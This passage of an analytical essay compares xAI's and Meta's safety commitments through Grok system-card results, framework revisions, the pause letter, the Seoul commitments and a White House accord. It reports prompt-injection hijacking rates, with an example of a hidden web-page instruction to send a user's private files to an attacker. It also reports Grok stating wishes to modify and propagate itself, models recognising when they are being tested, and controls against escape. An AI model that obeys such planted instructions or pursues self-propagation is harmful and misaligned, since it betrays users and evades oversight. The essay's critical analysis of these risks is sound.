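| helps with misuse in the audit when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| obeys an attacker's hidden instructions | 2% | 5% | 33% |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) suggests a common reason for the good and the bad results. Grok 4.20 follows instructions better, which xAI thinks may be why it lies less. For the same reason, it is more willing to help a developer whose system prompt encourages misuse. Some of the improvement in honesty may also come from changes to the MASK test, because the 43% that xAI lists for Grok 4 is the same figure it had reported for the original test.

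The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who lets Grok read email or browse the web on their behalf. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as "send the user's private files to this address." If Grok reads five such pages and each attack has an independent 33% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is about 86%. At Grok 4's rate of 2%, it would be about 10%. xAI nevertheless concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. That may be true of weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with the hijacking results.

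xAI also asked Grok 4.20 what it would choose to do if it had no duties or constraints. Grok expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. A model can pick up such answers from science fiction, so they are weak evidence of what it would actually do. But the draft of February 2025 had proposed measuring how much Grok wants to spread and whether it resists changes to its values, and xAI had dropped those limits from the final framework. A company that takes Musk's warnings seriously would have good reason to bring them back.

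By the summer of 2026, xAI was writing its reports mainly for customers. In July, it said the "primary purpose" of its Grok 4.5 report was to detail the model's capabilities, and the first chapter on safeguards began on page 14. The report came out six days after the launch. xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on the day it launched that model, but five days later it corrected the results of several tests, including those on honesty and self-harm.

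### Antisemitic posts and undressed photos

On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, Grok began spreading antisemitic ideas and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that this would be fixed. He then presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration, and neither he nor his team mentioned the episode.

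If Musk's explanation is right, xAI should have watched closely for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It did test for sycophancy by asking a factual question and suggesting a wrong answer. But four months later, it released Grok 4.1 with a sycophancy rate of 19% to 23%, about three times Grok 4's. This didn't break any rule, because xAI had set no limit for sycophancy. Grok 4.20 then did better than all its predecessors.

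xAI also measured political bias, by asking pairs of mirrored questions such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model judged whether Grok favoured one side, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4 scored 0.36. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without, and xAI left this test out of its reports on Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. For a company that promises a truth-seeking AI, these are poor results.

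The May 2025 TechCrunch article also mentions a report that Grok would undress women in photos when asked. Nearly eleven months later, xAI noted that Grok 4.20 could create images with a separate tool, Grok Imagine, but its safety report on the model included no tests of what those images might show.

These harms are very different from the ones Musk gives odds for. A fake nude can badly hurt the person it shows, and antisemitic posts can encourage violence, but neither brings humanity closer to extinction. A company could also be careless about offensive posts but careful about bioweapons, and xAI's filters for biology were stricter than its other safeguards.

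We can still learn about xAI's launch controls from these failures, because the same company decides when each model is ready. In July 2025, xAI launched a more powerful model a day after a public failure that it could not explain in detail. The posts involved may have come from something specific to the older version, in which case a delay would have achieved little, but a day was very little time to find that out.

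xAI's framework also relies on the public to find problems. The company explains that people can see Grok's posts on X and comment on them, which helps it identify risks and respond quickly. This works for an antisemitic post, which thousands of people see within minutes. It doesn't work for a private conversation about growing a virus, where the only witness is the person who wants the virus. xAI acknowledges that private use makes reports from outsiders less useful, so for the most dangerous requests it depends on testing before launch.

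### Who can stop a release?

In the draft, xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. The final version keeps the risk owners but doesn't list their areas. xAI doesn't name the owners or give them explicit power to block a launch, whereas Meta names the people who make its decisions. xAI also doesn't say how many people work on safety, and Musk didn't tell Patel how many were working on tools for looking inside Grok.

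xAI has revised its framework twice since August 2025, and its commitments have become less specific in some ways.

| Version | Limit on restricted biology and chemistry | Limit on dishonesty | If a running system makes a catastrophe more likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples only | Example: under 50% | xAI "would" shut it down temporarily |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 questions | Under 1 in 2 | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |
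| December 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| June 2026 | No number | No number | xAI "may" shut it down temporarily |

The change from "would" to "may" is small but revealing. It applies even after xAI has determined that keeping the system running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the risk. A promise to shut down the system in that case is the easiest one a worried developer could make, and xAI had been willing to make it in the draft. Lawyers like to keep a company's options open, though, and xAI would probably shut down such a system anyway.

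xAI (2025) wrote the December version to comply with a new California law on frontier AI, and it added some useful procedures. xAI committed to reviewing test results before deployment and made the risk owners responsible for periodic audits. It would also check for catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company, which matters because an AI could escape human control before the company sells it.

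The effect of the February 2026 merger with SpaceX on xAI's safety work is hard to isolate. The thorough report on Grok 4.20 came out two months later, so the new owner didn't stop this work immediately. The shift towards reports for customers came after that, around when Musk was reportedly judging the engineers' work by revenue per processor. The June 2026 framework borrows its categories from the European Union's code of practice for AI, so regulation probably influenced it more than the merger did.

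In that version, xAI (2026) required testing before public release and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. It will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". This commitment is firmer than the old one, which allowed exceptions, but outsiders can no longer check whether xAI keeps it. In 2025, anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that xAI had broken its rule. Two weeks after the new framework took effect, xAI described Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology as "sub-threshold". The model had scored 65.5% on the virology test, about three times the experts' average, and xAI didn't say what the threshold was.

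## Did Meta and xAI accept outside limits on AI development?

Both companies accepted some outside limits, but apart from laws that apply to them anyway, these were voluntary agreements that nobody can enforce. Musk endorsed more limits than Zuckerberg. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause, and in September 2026 he supported slower development, while Zuckerberg argued that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But Meta has done more than xAI to carry out the one agreement whose deadline has passed.

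| Date | Proposal | Musk and xAI | Zuckerberg and Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | All labs pause the development of more powerful AI for six months | Musk signed | Meta published Llama 2 that July |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments: set risk thresholds and respect them | xAI signed | Meta signed |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Labs slow down development at the frontier | Musk agreed | Zuckerberg disagreed |
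| 29 September 2026 | White House accord: internal controls and outside auditors | Musk signed | Zuckerberg signed |

### The pause letter

Musk called for AI regulation years before he founded xAI. Pastis recalls that Musk told US state governors in 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and needed oversight. Musk was still on OpenAI's board, so he was asking for limits on a lab he helped to run.

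In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprints the text, which describes "an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control.

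The moratorium would have held Musk back much less than OpenAI or Google. He launched xAI on 12 July 2023, when a pause that began in late March would have had about 11 weeks left. xAI compared its first model, Grok-1, with GPT-3.5, which was no longer OpenAI's best, so it could probably have trained Grok-1 while the leading labs paused. But launching xAI didn't contradict the letter, which asked all labs to stop together. The labs didn't stop, and in July Musk was still saying he would prefer a pause.

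According to Pastis, xAI said on its first website that Dan Hendrycks would advise the company. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which warns about the dangers of developing AI too quickly. An adviser may influence a company but can't stop it from releasing a model.

### What did both companies promise in Seoul?

On 21 May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes what they promised:

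- to assess a model's risks at every stage, from development to use
- to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be unacceptable
- to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds
- not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't sufficiently mitigate its risks.

Patel had asked Zuckerberg for written thresholds 33 days earlier and hadn't got a clear answer. By signing, Meta agreed to write them. The last promise also covers closed models and development, whereas Zuckerberg's mitigation condition was about publishing weights.

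Meta and xAI signed the same text at Seoul. Meta published a complete framework eight and a half months later. xAI published a draft with placeholder numbers a week after Meta's framework and did not finish it until August 2025, 15 months after Seoul.

Neither company faces a penalty for breaking these promises, and each decides for itself what counts as "sufficiently" mitigated. xAI released a coding model in August 2025 that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty, and nobody could make it withdraw the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened or voided pledges to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. That is somewhat harsh on Meta, whose framework still bars it from continuing to develop a "critical" model without safeguards that work. xAI isn't on that list, but the institute's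 reviewers complain that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he cited early signs of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted labs to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also asked for antitrust waivers, because competitors may break the law by agreeing to slow down.

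Musk responded, "Dario is right." His reply included no action or date, so it doesn't commit SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, but he committed his company to the outside evaluators and said it didn't need to wait for a waiver or new legislation, so anyone can check later whether OpenAI let the evaluators in.

Twelve days later, Musk predicted that SpaceX would match Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in two or three months. When someone pointed out that those companies might have better models by then, he said SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could reach "pole position" in about six months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*.

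This isn't quite as inconsistent as it sounds, because Amodei's proposal was about the frontier and SpaceX wasn't there. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told staff in August that xAI had "fallen behind". A company can catch up without advancing the frontier, but it can't take the lead that way. No company will slow down if each is willing to do so only once it is in front.

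### Why did Zuckerberg disagree?

Zuckerberg responded to the debate on 15 September, in the post about the delay of Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he argued labs already have a strong incentive to make their models safer, because customers will reject agents that disobey them. He gave the delay as an example and added that Meta hadn't called for everyone else to do the same first.

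That last remark was a fair criticism of some of his competitors. The Future of Life Institute notes that when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for a possible pause in the first half of 2026, they attached heavy conditions. Several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under verifiable terms, and none of the three offered to stop first.

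But customers only punish a developer for harm they notice and care about. A customer trying to grow smallpox wouldn't punish a developer whose agent helped him. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI trained the agents that attacked it. Zuckerberg also mentioned legal liability in the same post, which helps with harm to outsiders but works less well for the largest disasters.

Suppose delaying a model would cost its developer $2 billion in sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage to other people. The delay prevents $10 billion of expected damage, so it is worth it. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, its own expected loss from the accident is only $1 billion, and it saves money by taking the risk. A shared rule is most useful for delays like this one, which benefit the world but lose the company money. The delay of Muse also served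 Meta's own interests, so it wasn't one of these cases.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, took a similar position on the day of Zuckerberg's post. He said a company should pause if it notices that a product isn't safe, but should otherwise "run as fast as they can". His approach requires the company to notice the problem in time, which is difficult if a model recognises when it is being tested, as Muse Spark often did.

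Zuckerberg also said Meta was committing a significant majority of its computing power to serving people, not to a race for self-improving AI. That commitment could be a real limit if Meta stated the percentage and let an auditor check it.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after they had taken opposite sides, Musk and Zuckerberg signed the same document. President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and the heads of Google, Anthropic and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed it too. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four parts:

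1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't require companies to slow down or to withhold models above a set level of danger, so Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind about a slowdown. He called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

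The accord required little of Zuckerberg beyond what he had already offered. He had announced in August that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria, and with 61% of the votes he can largely decide who those directors are. The outside auditor was a bigger step for both companies. Musk had proposed a similar role to Fridman in 2023, an independent referee for the leading labs who would raise concerns in public. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board instead.

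Officials met the signatories on 3 December to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Meta and the others agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. The minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, a softer promise than the others. None of these deadlines had passed in the first week of December, so the verdict on both companies is "not yet due".

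### Limits that don't need a signature

A California law led xAI to add audits to its safety framework in December 2025, something the company's own promises had not made it do. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI.

The federal government has intervened more directly with other companies. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

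An order like this works for closed models because the developer can switch off access. It would come too late for Muse Spark Open, so a regulator that wants to limit open weights has to act before the developer releases them.

Three bills in Congress would give the government that power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

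- The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models improve.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

All three were only proposals on 4 December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so companies would have until mid-2028 to comply with those parts even if it were enacted in January 2027.

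These bills would be a much better test than the accord of whether both men accept outside limits. If Musk supported the SAFE AI Act, he would be supporting a legal duty for his own company to act on his statement that "Dario is right." The MONITOR Act would be harder for Zuckerberg to accept, because it would let the government overrule Meta's decision to publish a model.

### How do outside experts grade the two companies?

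In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta got a D+ and came fourth of nine companies, while xAI got an F and came seventh. Anthropic came first with a C+.

| Area | Meta | xAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D− | C+ |
| Current harms | D− | F | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C− | D | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
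| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | B+ |

Meta scored slightly higher than xAI, and the gap between Meta and Anthropic was twice as large. Both companies failed in existential safety, which covers plans, research and internal controls for AI that may match or exceed people. xAI failed even though Musk has warned about that kind of AI for over a decade.

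To produce these grades, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. It used public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

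Small differences in the grades are weak evidence. Each expert's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The institute also can't distinguish a company that does good safety work in private from one that does none. Meta answered the survey and xAI, for the first time, did not, which may account for part of the gap between them. Staying silent about safety is a failing in a company that asks the public to trust it, but it is different from not doing the work.

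At least one criticism of xAI is overstated. The report says there is no evidence of "any ongoing engagement with existential-safety concerns", but in April xAI had described how outside testers examined Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming. The reviewers' other main complaint, that xAI's thresholds don't bind it, fits what happened with the coding model.

The index also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Zuckerberg could reasonably object to Meta losing credit over a policy disagreement. But the reviewers held xAI to the same standard, so the objection casts more doubt on Meta's low grade than on its lead over xAI.

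The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, which probably helped both companies because it excludes what they did afterward. xAI removed its two numerical limits later that month. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, which is relevant because one indicator is whether a company protects its safeguards against fine-tuning.

Meta hasn't always scored higher than xAI. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, Meta failed in the first edition, while xAI was among the companies with a D+ or lower. Both had a D by late 2025. Meta then published its revised framework and the preparedness report on Muse Spark, which gave the reviewers more to grade. They still wanted Meta to let outsiders audit the framework and to stop enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, because it discourages people from reporting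 problems.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks companies' published safety frameworks, supplied the indicators and some of the evidence the institute used for that area, so SaferAI's own ranking is not a fully independent check on those grades.

### Was Musk's support for limits sincere?

Musk had commercial reasons to want slower development. Suppose xAI is six months behind the leaders and moving at the same pace. If the leaders halved their pace and xAI didn't, xAI would catch up in a year.

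SpaceX also rents computing power to its competitors. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports that Google's contract is for $920 million a month and that Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. Together, the two contracts would bring in about $12 billion a quarter, nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business earned in the second quarter of 2026. A slowdown in training wouldn't necessarily reduce this income. Amodei estimates that companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of what today's AI could offer, so AI developers would still need a lot of processors to serve customers.

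But Meta was also behind the leaders and would have gained just as much time to catch up, and Zuckerberg still opposed the slowdown. There could be a commercial explanation for this too, since Meta was four weeks from launching Muse Wonder, its strongest model. One can also say that Amodei and Altman wanted to protect their lead. But since we could find a selfish motive for any position in this debate or for its opposite, finding one is weak evidence of why someone took that position.

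Musk's and Zuckerberg's earlier statements are a better guide to what they believe, and both men were probably sincere. Musk asked for regulation in 2017, when it would have applied to OpenAI, and has kept asking since. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that he worried about one institution having far more powerful AI than everyone else, and he again called for "the right balance of power" in his September post.

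Commercial interests explain the companies' conduct better than their leaders' stated views do. When xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, xAI broke its own rule to keep the launch date, which is hard to reconcile with its founder's alarm about AI. Meta hasn't faced such a clear choice in public, because withholding the weights of its best models also helps it sell them. Its better record on frameworks and surveys may have less to do with Zuckerberg's views than with Meta being a much older company, with large legal departments and long experience with regulators.

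Musk could show that he is willing to make sacrifices for his convictions without waiting for Congress. In November, he said that Anthropic wanted to rent much more computing power. He could rent it only to labs that let in outside evaluators, and hold SpaceX to the same rule. If SpaceX takes the lead around March 2027, as he predicted, a slowdown would no longer help it catch up, so his support for one would be much stronger evidence of his convictions than it was in September.
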